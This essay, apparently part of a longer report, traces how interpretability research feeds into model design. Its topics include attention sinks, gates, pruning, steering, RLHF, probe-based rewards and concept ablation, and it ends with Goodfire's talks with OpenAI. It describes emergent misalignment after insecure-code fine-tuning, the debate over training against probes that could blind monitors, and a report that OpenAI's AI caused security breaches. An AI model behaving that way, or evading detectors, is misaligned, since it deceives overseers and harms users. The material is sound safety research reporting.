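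| What Llama-2-13B keeps | Perplexity on a long book |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The last row shows that the position of the first tokens matters much more than their content. The arithmetic of the weights explains the collapse. Suppose a sink has a score of 8 and 1,023 other tokens have scores of 0. The sink takes 74% of the weight and the others share 26%. Without the sink, the others share 100%, so a head that should have contributed little now adds almost four times as much of their average to the model's vectors. This happens in many heads at once.

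Keeping four tokens let several families of models run stably on streams of four million tokens. It was up to 22.2 times as fast as the working alternative, which recomputes the recent window for every new token. The model still forgets whatever has left the window, and the improvement varied between models. Falcon-7B's perplexity fell only from 17.9 to 12.1. But the method needed no retraining, and companies adopted it quickly. Intel added it to its software in October 2023, followed in December by Hugging Face, which maintains the most widely used library of open models, and in January 2024 by Nvidia.

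### Models with a built-in sink

Instead of protecting the first tokens, designers can give each head somewhere else to put its spare weight. OpenAI did this in the two open models it released in August 2025, with 117 and 21 billion weights. Each head learns a number s, which enters only the bottom of the fraction:

wᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^s + Σⱼ e^(xⱼ))

The weights can now add up to less than one. If a head gives three tokens a score of −4 each, the ordinary formula assigns each a third of the weight. With s = 0, each gets 1.7%, and the head adds almost nothing. The engineer Evan Miller had proposed the s = 0 case, which adds 1 to the denominator, in 2023.

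OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the learned number as "similar to" both Miller's proposal and attention sinks. MIT Han Lab reports that OpenAI explicitly attributed the design to the lab's work, but the model card's wording doesn't support that claim. OpenAI gave no results for a model without the number, so the fact that it adopted the idea doesn't show how much the idea helped.

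Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) includes such a comparison. Xiaomi wanted to save computation by limiting most layers to the latest 128 tokens. It trained several versions of a model with 32 billion weights and tested them on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

| Version | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer sees the whole text | 57.3 | 54.7 | 34.2 |
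| Most layers see 128 tokens, no learned sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 36.9 |
| Most layers see 128 tokens, learned sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 36.9 |

The sink added 3.4 points on MMLU and 3.7 on BBH, enough to overtake the more resource-intensive design, but made no difference on GSM8K. Xiaomi then used it in MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights and uses the short window in 39 of its 48 layers. On long texts, this cuts the memory for keys and values and the computation for attention almost sixfold.

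The result doesn't always hold. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports that a model with the same kind of sink still performed worse when three in every four layers had a short window. Giving those layers more key and value heads brought its performance close to that of the full-attention version. A built-in sink seems to make more efficient forms of attention easier to use, but the rest of the design also has to suit them.

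### Gates

A third approach leaves the formula alone and changes what happens after it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, most of them at Alibaba, multiplied each head's output y by a gate computed from the current token's vector x:

y′ = y ⊙ σ(xW)

σ outputs numbers between 0 and 1, and the matrix W is learned in training. When a head has nothing to contribute, its gate can be near 0, so it no longer needs a sink. In a model with 15 billion weights, the average share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Performance also improved, but a comparison of several gates suggests that removing the sink was not the main reason.

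| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| On each head's output, separate for each head | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| On each head's output, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| On the values, before the head averages them | 5.820 | 29.7% |

The shared gate gives 85% of the improvement in perplexity but leaves almost two thirds of the sink in place. Qiu and colleagues credit two other effects. Without a gate, the matrix that produces the values and the one that processes the head's output amount to a single linear step, and a gate between them lets the layer compute more. Gates close to 0 also filter out material irrelevant to the current token. Extra weights alone don't explain the benefit. The best gate added 201 million, while adding 400 million to other parts of the model lowered perplexity only to 5.964.

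Removing the sink may matter more for long texts. Two models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens scored about the same on a retrieval test at that length, 79.5% for the ordinary model and 79.8% for the gated one. When Qiu's team extended both to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how they represent position, the ordinary model scored 31.7% and the gated one 58.8%. The team suspects that sinks adapt badly to the adjustment, but has no rigorous explanation.

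Some of the gains shrink with more training. In a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity only from 6.18 to 6.13 and raised the MMLU score from 59.1 to 59.6. The gate also made training more stable, which lets engineers use higher learning rates. In one comparison at a high learning rate, the ordinary model failed to train while the gated one did well.

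Qiu and colleagues report that Alibaba used the gate in Qwen3-Next. Their paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the award committee expected designers to adopt the idea widely (NeurIPS 2025). Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, uses gates in its full-attention layers, and Kimi (2026) says they make attention more selective. Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from its computing power as its predecessor did, but this figure combines every change to the architecture, data and training, so outsiders can't tell how much the gates contributed.

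Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, point out that Moonshot published benchmark scores for K3 but no measurements of its attention sinks. In their own models the gate did not have its published effect, but those models had only about a million weights, so this is weak evidence about K3. They also found that changing the training objective removed almost all of the sink without any change to the architecture.

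### What the sink case says about the 2023 claim

Chan's claim no longer holds for the study of model internals in general. Engineers noticed an odd internal pattern, worked out its cause and used the explanation to make models that run longer or cost less. In Xiaomi's comparison, a part designed around this pattern helped at a model size of 32 billion weights, and companies have built related parts into much larger models.

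This work is weaker evidence of absorption, because much of it never aimed at understanding for its own sake. Xiao wanted models to handle longer conversations, and Alibaba's team wanted to know which gates improve a model. The clearest example of understanding research came earlier, in 2019, when Kevin Clark and colleagues examined BERT, a language model from Google. They found heads that put most of their attention on punctuation and on a marker that separates passages, and suggested that a head does this when its function doesn't apply to the input. MIT Han Lab names their study as a precedent.

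Several groups reached related ideas within a few months in 2023, so the counterfactual contribution of each was probably small. Besides Xiao and Miller, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm published gates that let attention heads do nothing without producing the extreme values that make a model hard to compress. Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that image models were using dull patches of background as scratch space, and added a few spare tokens, called registers, for that purpose. Registers raised one large model's score from 46.6 to 47.9 on a test of labelling every pixel in a scene, and Meta kept them in DINOv3, its 2025 image model with seven billion weights.

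The case also weakens the argument that interpretability had produced few gains only because its tools were poor. Xiao's main tool was a plot of where the model's attention goes, which researchers had been making for years. He found something useful because he was investigating a failure that engineers already wanted to fix. Better tools might still produce larger gains.

Potts answers the bitter lesson by denying that improvements based on interpretability have to build human knowledge into a model. For instance, researchers who studied how transformers represent position found schemes that extend to longer texts, which helped make today's long context windows possible. His answer also fits attention sinks well, because a learned number in each head contains no theory of language and the model can use it or ignore it.

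### Pruning layers and steering reasoning

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 200 papers on using interpretability in practice, and sorts the uses into better alignment, better capability and greater efficiency. It argues that growth in model size, data and computing power is running into bottlenecks, so further progress will have to come from "surgically improving the model from the 'inside'". The list shows that many people are trying this, but it doesn't show whether their methods beat simpler ones that don't look inside a model.

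Layer pruning is a good test. Researchers can compare a token's vector before and after a layer to see how much the layer changed it. In 2024 Xin Men and colleagues at the Chinese company Baichuan scored each layer by

1 − cos(vector before, vector after)

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. They deleted the ten lowest-scoring of the 40 layers in Llama-2-13B without any retraining, and its MMLU score fell by only about three points. Tasks in which the model had to write text suffered more.

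Andrey Gromov and colleagues pruned models with up to 70 billion weights and then retrained them briefly. Some could lose up to half their layers before they stopped being able to answer multiple-choice questions. The team also tried deleting the deepest layers except the very last, without measuring anything, and after retraining this worked almost as well. The detailed measurements therefore added little to the useful discovery that many deep layers are dispensable.

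Nvidia tested pruning on a model in practical use, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. It made one smaller version by removing half of the 32 layers and another of similar size by narrowing the layers. After retraining on 94 billion tokens to imitate the larger model, the shallower version ran about 2.7 times as fast as the original and the narrower one 1.8 times as fast. Their MMLU scores were about 59 and 61, compared with 65 for the original. Pruning makes AI cheaper to run, but most of the recovery in performance came from the retraining.

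Steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activity, can also target reasoning. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, researchers have found directions in this activity that correspond to reasoning behaviours such as backtracking, and many of these directions already exist in models without special training in reasoning. That training seems largely to teach a model when to use them. Steering works best after the model has finished setting up the problem, and steering too strongly can make the model return to its original behaviour.

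Constantin Venhoff and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 on models with up to 32 billion weights. On two sets of mathematics problems, steering ordinary models on about 12% of tokens closed up to 91% of the gap between them and models trained for reasoning. The researchers used the trained reasoning model to decide when to steer, so their method explains what the training did but does not replace it.

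Viacheslav Sinii and colleagues came closer to a practical method. They froze all of a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train just one steering vector per layer. The resulting model was as good at mathematics as one trained entirely with reinforcement learning, but no better. The method does save a great deal of storage. For a model with eight billion weights, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the vectors contain 131,072 numbers in total, equal to 0.0016% of the number of weights.

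Simple instructions are an even harder baseline to beat. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Potts, compared ways of getting two Gemma models, with two and nine billion weights, to include a given concept in their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every steering method they tried. They did not test reasoning, but their comparison shows why steering results are hard to interpret when the only baseline is the unsteered model.

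### The Safetywashing study

Case studies like these are slow, and their results depend on which cases people choose. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to test more systematically whether the benchmarks that safety researchers use measure anything apart from general capability.

They collected the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For each test they subtracted the average score and divided by the standard deviation, so that all the tests were on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that best captures how the models differ. Model m's capability score is

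cₘ = Σᵦ vᵦ zₘᵦ

where zₘᵦ is its standardised result on test b and vᵦ is the weight of that test. With only two tests that tend to rise together, the weights are equal, at 1/√2. A model that is one standard deviation above average on the first and two on the second then scores 3/√2, or about 2.1. In the real data this one number accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation between models.

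Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that two neighbours swap places, Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It was also strong for tests of moral judgement and some of the hard question sets that researchers use to study how people could supervise stronger AI. It was much weaker for benchmarks of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. For calibration, the correlation depended on the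 formula, because one common measure also rewards accuracy and so rises with capability, while another does not. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse on safety because they knew more.

The study gives good reason to doubt a company's claim that a higher TruthfulQA score shows progress in safety, since the next larger model would probably have scored higher anyway. Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report their benchmarks' correlation with capability and try to keep it low.

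But the correlation doesn't measure how much capability a research programme has caused. It compares finished models, which differ in size, data and training. Suppose safety researchers invent a method that adds ten points to every model's safety score without changing capability. The models' ranks would stay the same, and so would the correlation. Researchers might also study a property unrelated to capability and, along the way, discover an attention design that every company adopts, yet their benchmark would still show little correlation with capability.

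This kind of study largely excludes interpretability because few interpretability results are scores on safety benchmarks. The correlations could not have shown whether research on attention sinks or induction heads would improve architectures.

### Human feedback training as a comparison

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a much larger example of safety researchers' work becoming a product method. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems to pursue goals that nobody can write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the robot could do a backflip.

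The method trains a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices. If it gives answers A and B the rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A difference of 1 in A's favour corresponds to 73%. Training then pushes the main model towards answers that get a high reward and penalises it for drifting too far from its starting point.

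OpenAI applied this to GPT-3 in early 2022 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

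Yet InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading and translation, and mixing ordinary text back into the training only partly solved the problem. A score like the one in *Safetywashing* could therefore have shown little spillover into capabilities, or even a loss. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with nearly the same RLHF method, and gained an enormous number of users. Standard tests mostly measured what a model could do with a carefully written prompt, and RLHF made that ability available to anyone who typed a question.

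In January 2023 Christiano judged that research on RLHF had a positive net effect. He thought RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. The more important it became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it anyway. He expected safety research to account for only a small part of overall capability gains, since safety researchers were few and were not trying to speed up progress. Holding the method back might also have led people to underestimate their models and then be surprised by a sudden jump in capability. He also saw a benefit for alignment researchers, who he thought needed a simple method that worked before they could study the harder problems it leaves unsolved.

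Critics, including Oliver Habryka, replied that ChatGPT had drawn a lot of money and attention into AI. Christiano was judging his own work only two months after ChatGPT appeared, and his claim about commercial importance has held up less well than his other claims. His claim that others would have developed RLHF is more convincing, because companies had strong reasons to make their models follow instructions. But even a year's delay might have mattered, and nobody has a good estimate of how long the delay would have been.

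Compared with this, the known gains from interpretability are small. Pruning and built-in sinks reduce costs, and steering has mostly reproduced what training or a good prompt can already do. RLHF spread much more widely because it fixed a problem every customer could see.

### What a sound measurement would need

A fair count would start from a sample of findings chosen before anyone knew which were useful. Potts collected successes and Chan was responding to one famous case, so neither could estimate what fraction of interpretability results are useful. Someone could take every interpretability paper from a given year and track its use for three or four years in citations, code and the technical reports of new models.

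To measure how much each finding that reached practice adds to capability, engineers would have to test models with and without the borrowed part at several sizes, using equal computing power. They would also have to compare it with an alternative, such as deleting the last layers or writing a better prompt. Xiaomi compared versions with and without a sink, but at only one size. Rizwan and colleagues have added another useful safeguard by deciding, before they measure K3, which results will count as a pass or a failure.

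The contribution of understanding research depends on both the size of a gain and how much sooner the research made it available. Suppose a new design reaches the same performance with 5% less computing power, and understanding research brought it forward by four months. The research then contributed 5% of what adopters spent on computing in those months, or about six days' worth. If engineers would have needed two more years to find the design, the contribution is about 36 days' worth. Estimating the delay therefore matters as much as the experiment that measures the gain. Even this calculation can leave out the largest effect, which in the case of RLHF may be the investment that a more useful product attracts.

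The same study would have to count improvements in safety, since a research programme with some spillover into capabilities may still be worth having if it also makes dangerous behaviour easier to detect. It would also need the cooperation of AI companies, because only they can afford to repeat the comparisons at full size and know which findings they have used in their unpublished models, including any obtained by using probes in training.

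## Training models with interpretability tools, 2025–2026

Researchers normally use a probe to inspect a finished model, for example to decide how far to trust an answer. In 2025 and 2026 several groups built probes and similar tools into training, so that the readings helped determine what a model learned. Engineers who do this absorb the research instrument itself, and they may lose an independent way to check the finished model, which was not a risk with H3.

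### A probe as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer. A program can score mathematics or code, but checking a long biography means looking up each claim. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gets the score from probes instead. The team, all at the interpretability company Goodfire, reasoned that a model often carries information about whether a claim is true even when it can't express it.

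A simple probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the model's vector for a token, and w and b come from training on labelled examples. If w·h + b is 2, the probe gives a probability of 88%. Goodfire's probes are somewhat more complex, because they combine the vectors of several tokens. The method has five steps.

1. Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights, answers questions from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.
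2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picks out the factual claims and checks them by web search. The team uses these labels to train one probe that finds claims and another that predicts which are false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets it back in a separate conversation and must maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Two more probes score the response, one for retractions and one for corrections. The team trained these on Gemini's grades too.
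5. Reinforcement learning adjusts Gemma's weights towards responses with a high reward.

The reward is a product:

R = legibility × relevance × p

The original Gemma scores the first two from the text of the response, so a response that scores well on the probe but is hard to read earns little. Retracting is easier to learn than correcting, so the team also steered training towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. The reward probes measure activity in a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the response, rather than in the model being trained.

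After 360 training steps, the full system made 42 false claims for every 100 the original model would have made, a 58% reduction. Of the 58 fewer claims, 10 were due to the trained model making fewer mistakes before any correction. Another 35 were due to Gemma writing more carefully after seeing the corrections that the system inserted into the text as it wrote. The corrections themselves removed the other 13, after allowing for any new errors.

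Much of this reduction did not depend on training with the probes. The untrained Gemma had a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and inserted corrections. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and handled the rest badly, so it dealt properly with about a third of all its false claims.

The best evidence that looking inside the model helped comes from a comparison with Gemma's own judgement. The team had the untrained Gemma write 256 responses to each false claim, then picked one using either the probes or Gemma's own marks out of ten. Using the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for scoring the same steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search, although the team still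 needed Gemini's labels to train the probes.

The trained Gemma made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not reduce its errors by claiming less. Its score on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while most other standard scores barely moved. One weakness is that the final evaluation used the same Gemini set-up that had produced the training labels, although the team also audited results by hand. Another is that the text sometimes became incoherent after repeated corrections.

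*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a similar method for AI agents that answer questions from retrieved documents. The reward is calculated from the size of certain attention heads' outputs. As in Goodfire's work, the part that computes the reward stays frozen during training.

### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

The second method controls what a model learns from its data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is hard to foresee because the code doesn't mention dictators. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

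Later that year Helena Casademunt, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning. They find the directions in a model's activity that correspond to an unwanted concept, and delete them every time the model processes a training example:

h′ = h − U(Uᵀh)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions. In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model has to learn its task without the deleted part, and the researchers switch the deletion off after training. On insecure code, this cut misaligned answers to about a tenth without making the model worse at the training task.

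Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the unwanted directions in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Only the instruction changed, so the difference in activity reflected how the model represented the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay largely in the same few directions.

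Deleting those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while deleting the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding them to a model with no harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is strong evidence that the directions influence misalignment, at least in the one model tested. The deletion also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. That was acceptable here because the behaviour was harmful, but a company that fine-tunes a model wants it to learn the task.

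A gentler version penalises a concept instead of deleting it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, started with a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had trained for Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. They compared the model's features before and after harmful fine-tuning. They kept those that could cause misalignment in the original model when strengthened and reduce it in the harmful model when weakened. Then they fine-tuned the original again with an extra term in the loss:

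λ Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

Here zₖ is the current strength of feature k, zₖ⁰ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model, and λ scales the penalty. If the original strength is 2, the penalty is 9λ when training raises it to 5 and zero when training lowers it to 1. Features associated with good behaviour are instead penalised when their strength falls below the original.

Each fine-tuning run used 5,900 examples of deliberately bad output, such as wrong financial advice or vulnerable code. Across six subjects, the penalty cut misalignment by 93% on average. Performance on the trained task fell by about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that the penalty balanced these effects better than several alternatives, including a penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to the original model's. But misalignment came back when they trained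 for much longer.

Stopping training earlier may prevent much emergent misalignment without interpretability tools. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds that early stopping avoids it completely in most cases and keeps more than 90% of task performance. Early stopping worked for code but not for reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. Concept removal is therefore most valuable in cases like the medical one, where researchers should compare it with early stopping.

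### Intentional design

In February 2026 Goodfire made both kinds of method part of a larger programme. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's co-founder and chief scientist, Tom McGrath, criticises ordinary training as guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. He wants developers to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep.

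His illustration is a text that solves simple mathematics in the speech of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate. For each feature i in a sparse autoencoder, Goodfire calculates

aᵢ = average over tokens of zᵢ (dᵢ · g)

where zᵢ is how active the feature is, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to changes in the model's activity at that token. A large value means that the example would affect that feature a lot. The pirate text affects features for mathematics and pirate speech, but also ones for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So". If a user then writes that the model should stop talking like a pirate, the system can match the complaint to the features' labels and block that part of the lesson.

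McGrath says that simply deleting the pirate directions from the update does not work. Nadaf's experiment is consistent with this. Applying the deletion to the weight updates instead of the activity left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the deletion. McGrath says other algorithms do work, and he names concept ablation as one of his inspirations.

McGrath expects two benefits. First, a sentence of feedback contains much more information than a single score, so models could learn from far fewer examples. Second, a language model with a written constitution could watch the training and decide what another model should learn from each example, which would help with alignment. The first benefit is a capability gain, and both would come from the same techniques. There are few measurable results so far. McGrath writes that current techniques handle only relatively simple behaviours,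 and that the meanings of a model's parts may change during training, which would make their labels out of date.

He also denies that intentional design builds human rules into a network, and argues that it fits the bitter lesson because it uses more computation in training. His argument resembles Christopher Potts's defence of interpretability in general. It will be convincing if the method still helps in the largest models, but the published tests used models with at most a few tens of billions of weights.

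### Investors and customers

Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, less than a year after its founding, in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Anthropic also took part, making its first direct investment in another company, according to Longterm Wiki. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

Most of Goodfire's known work with outside partners is unrelated to training leading language models. Its published research list includes probes that detect personal information for Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, studies of the Arc Institute's genome model Evo 2, and a search for signs of Alzheimer's disease. Later entries deal with training data. The research institute Ai2 reports that Goodfire used the institute's open training pipeline to predict changes in behaviour before a full training run and to trace a loss of safety to individual training examples.

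The list also includes papers led by Lucius Bushnaq, who in 2023 wanted safety researchers to prepare confidentiality agreements. Capable interpretability researchers were now working at a company with investors to satisfy, but they were still publishing their research.

### Can a tool used in training still serve as a check?

Training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, warned about this in 2022. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" and said developers should train only on a model's final output. On this view, interpretability is like a test set, which engineers keep out of training so they can measure the result accurately. A good reading from a probe is weaker evidence if the probe was used to train the model.

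Some critics objected more to selling the research than to the research itself. One wrote that Goodfire's whole value now lay in measuring misalignment and training against the measurement, which would probably make interpretability harder for everyone. Another thought the burden of proof would fall on the wrong side, because AI companies adopt whatever is useful unless someone has already shown that it does damage. If so, a company could sell a method that seems to stop models from cheating at their tasks long before anyone could test it independently.

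Neel Nanda replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argued that all training pushes a model towards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he saw no reason in principle why that stand-in could be based on behaviour but not on internal activity. He added that some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as ensuring that a model doesn't behave well only because it knows it is being watched. Nobody yet knew whether interpretability was good enough to serve as a test set, and Nanda wrote that "we don't have lie detectors that I trust."

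Nanda was defending research, and he wasn't sure that companies should use the results in their strongest models. He thought some versions were more promising than others:

- He preferred methods that choose between two things a model could easily learn from the same data, as concept ablation does, to methods that oppose what the task requires.
- He was more worried about retraining the probe again and again during training than about leaving it fixed.
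- He guessed that purely commercial uses, such as tidier code, would do less harm to auditing than attempts to train away dangerous behaviour.

The last guess is a problem for anyone who wants to allow safety uses and forbid capability uses, because the uses that matter most for safety may also be the most likely to spoil the tools that safety researchers depend on.

Nanda also expected little immediate risk because changing a large company's training software is difficult. Another participant answered that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying. The discussion also turned up a precedent in RLHF, where the reward model is often a language model with a simple linear readout on its last layer, which is nearly the same thing as a probe. Companies have trained against such readouts for years, though engineers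 build them to score answers and don't later rely on them to detect deception.

McGrath accepted that using interpretability tools for training conflicts with using them for testing. He proposed training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, because they run constantly. A final test happens once, so it can use slower tools, including AI agents that investigate the model. He admitted that this works only to the extent that the two sets differ, and most successful tools so far share the same basic assumptions. In forum comments, he added that he would endorse such training for a risky system, such as a leading company's next model, only after someone had found a strong solution to this problem. He also said that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence.

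Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* gives the narrowest defence. Byrnes agrees with the critics that the straightforward version of such training is "almost definitely a very bad idea" for language models, unless interpretability someday becomes good enough to withstand the training pressure. He makes an exception for systems built more like a brain. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must be turning beliefs into rewards. Byrnes argues that this works because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately, so a reward changes what a person wants without directly rewriting the beliefs from which the brain calculated it.

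A few days later Byrnes added a correction saying an indirect form of the problem could still occur, and he does not claim the approach will succeed. Language models have no such clean division. One reader suggested restricting the updates to whichever weights hold a model's desires, but said it wasn't clear that such weights exist. Byrnes's argument therefore gives little support to what Goodfire is doing, as he made clear.

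The best evidence for Goodfire comes from its own experiment. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on both the trained Gemma and the frozen copy, and the success rates were essentially the same, so training had not visibly damaged the probes. They say further training might change this. Hallucination is also an easy case, because Gemini can look up claims to check whether the model really improved. Internal tools may be the only way to check whether a model is secretly pursuing another goal, since that can't be looked up, and success with hallucinations is little evidence that the tools would still work after training in that case.

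### The talks with OpenAI

In February a critic told McGrath that Goodfire's natural customers would be the companies building the most powerful models, and that one of them would probably buy Goodfire. McGrath thought this highly unlikely because there are only a few such companies, each would want exclusive rights, and any of them could soon do the work itself. He did not rule out selling monitoring tools, which he considered almost certainly harmless, or techniques that help alignment while raising capability by a small, limited amount. Nanda agreed that the business would be poor, and doubted that a lab would pay more than about $25 million for a method it could rediscover.

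By autumn 2026, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published that November, reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times during the summer, when OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the talks concerned an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

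The acquisition did not happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it was not acquired. The two companies still agreed to work together. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would assess its models from within. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the models' internal activity, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

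Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, but he was happy that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. His earlier rule doesn't forbid it, because analysing a training run is different from putting a probe in the reward. That difference could shrink in practice if OpenAI's researchers keep changing a run until Goodfire's tools show nothing wrong. They would then also be selecting for good readings, only more slowly and with people making the decisions. McGrath's plan to reserve some tools for testing would help here too.

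The $5 billion figure shows how much OpenAI valued Goodfire, but not what OpenAI wanted it for. A company that has just had security breaches may want interpretability for safety, but it could also use the same staff and software to improve its next model. Even so, McGrath's prediction about customers held for only nine months.

### Which gains are which

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika's distinction between accuracy and honesty helps classify the hallucination results. Correcting a false date makes a model more accurate, so the trained Gemma's corrections make it both a better product and a safer one. Withdrawing the date because of uncertainty makes a model more honest without adding to its knowledge, so Gemma's retractions are mainly a safety gain.

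| Result | Capability gain | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|
| Retracting false claims | Little | Yes |
| Correcting false claims | Yes | Yes |
| A cheap reward for tasks that programs can't check | Possibly large | Possibly large |
| Preventing emergent misalignment | Little so far | Yes, in models of up to about 32 billion weights |
| Learning from a sentence of feedback | Large if it works | Depends on the feedback |

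The third row probably matters most for capabilities. Companies already have cheap ways to score mathematics and code, but not most other work. If models contain usable information about the quality of a legal argument or a business plan, the method that rewarded Gemma for good corrections could also reward good arguments and plans, at about a ninetieth of the cost of a strong AI judge if the savings carried over. Prasad and colleagues want to try it next to reduce flattery, which would make a model more honest, and to shorten needlessly long code, which would mostly be a convenience for programmers.

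Concept removal is closer to a pure safety method, but it could also let companies train on cheaper, less carefully selected data by blocking unwanted lessons. The experiments can't show how well this would work, because the task meant to be preserved was itself harmful, such as giving bad financial advice. A trial on ordinary business data would be more informative, especially if it included early stopping and a check for side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) sets out such a check for a related method, which adds an unwanted direction during training to reduce the pressure on the model to learn it. At each intervention strength, the check measures the model's general knowledge and willingness to answer dangerous requests, as well as the trait the method is meant to suppress.

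## How interpretability is justified and to whom, 2020–2026

Since 2020, people have justified interpretability as a natural science, a safety measure, a commercial advantage and a way for the United States to stay ahead in AI. The methods are much the same in each case, but the people who pay for them expect different results. The researchers who started the field mainly offered knowledge, while Goodfire sells interpretability as a way to design better models.

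### A natural science

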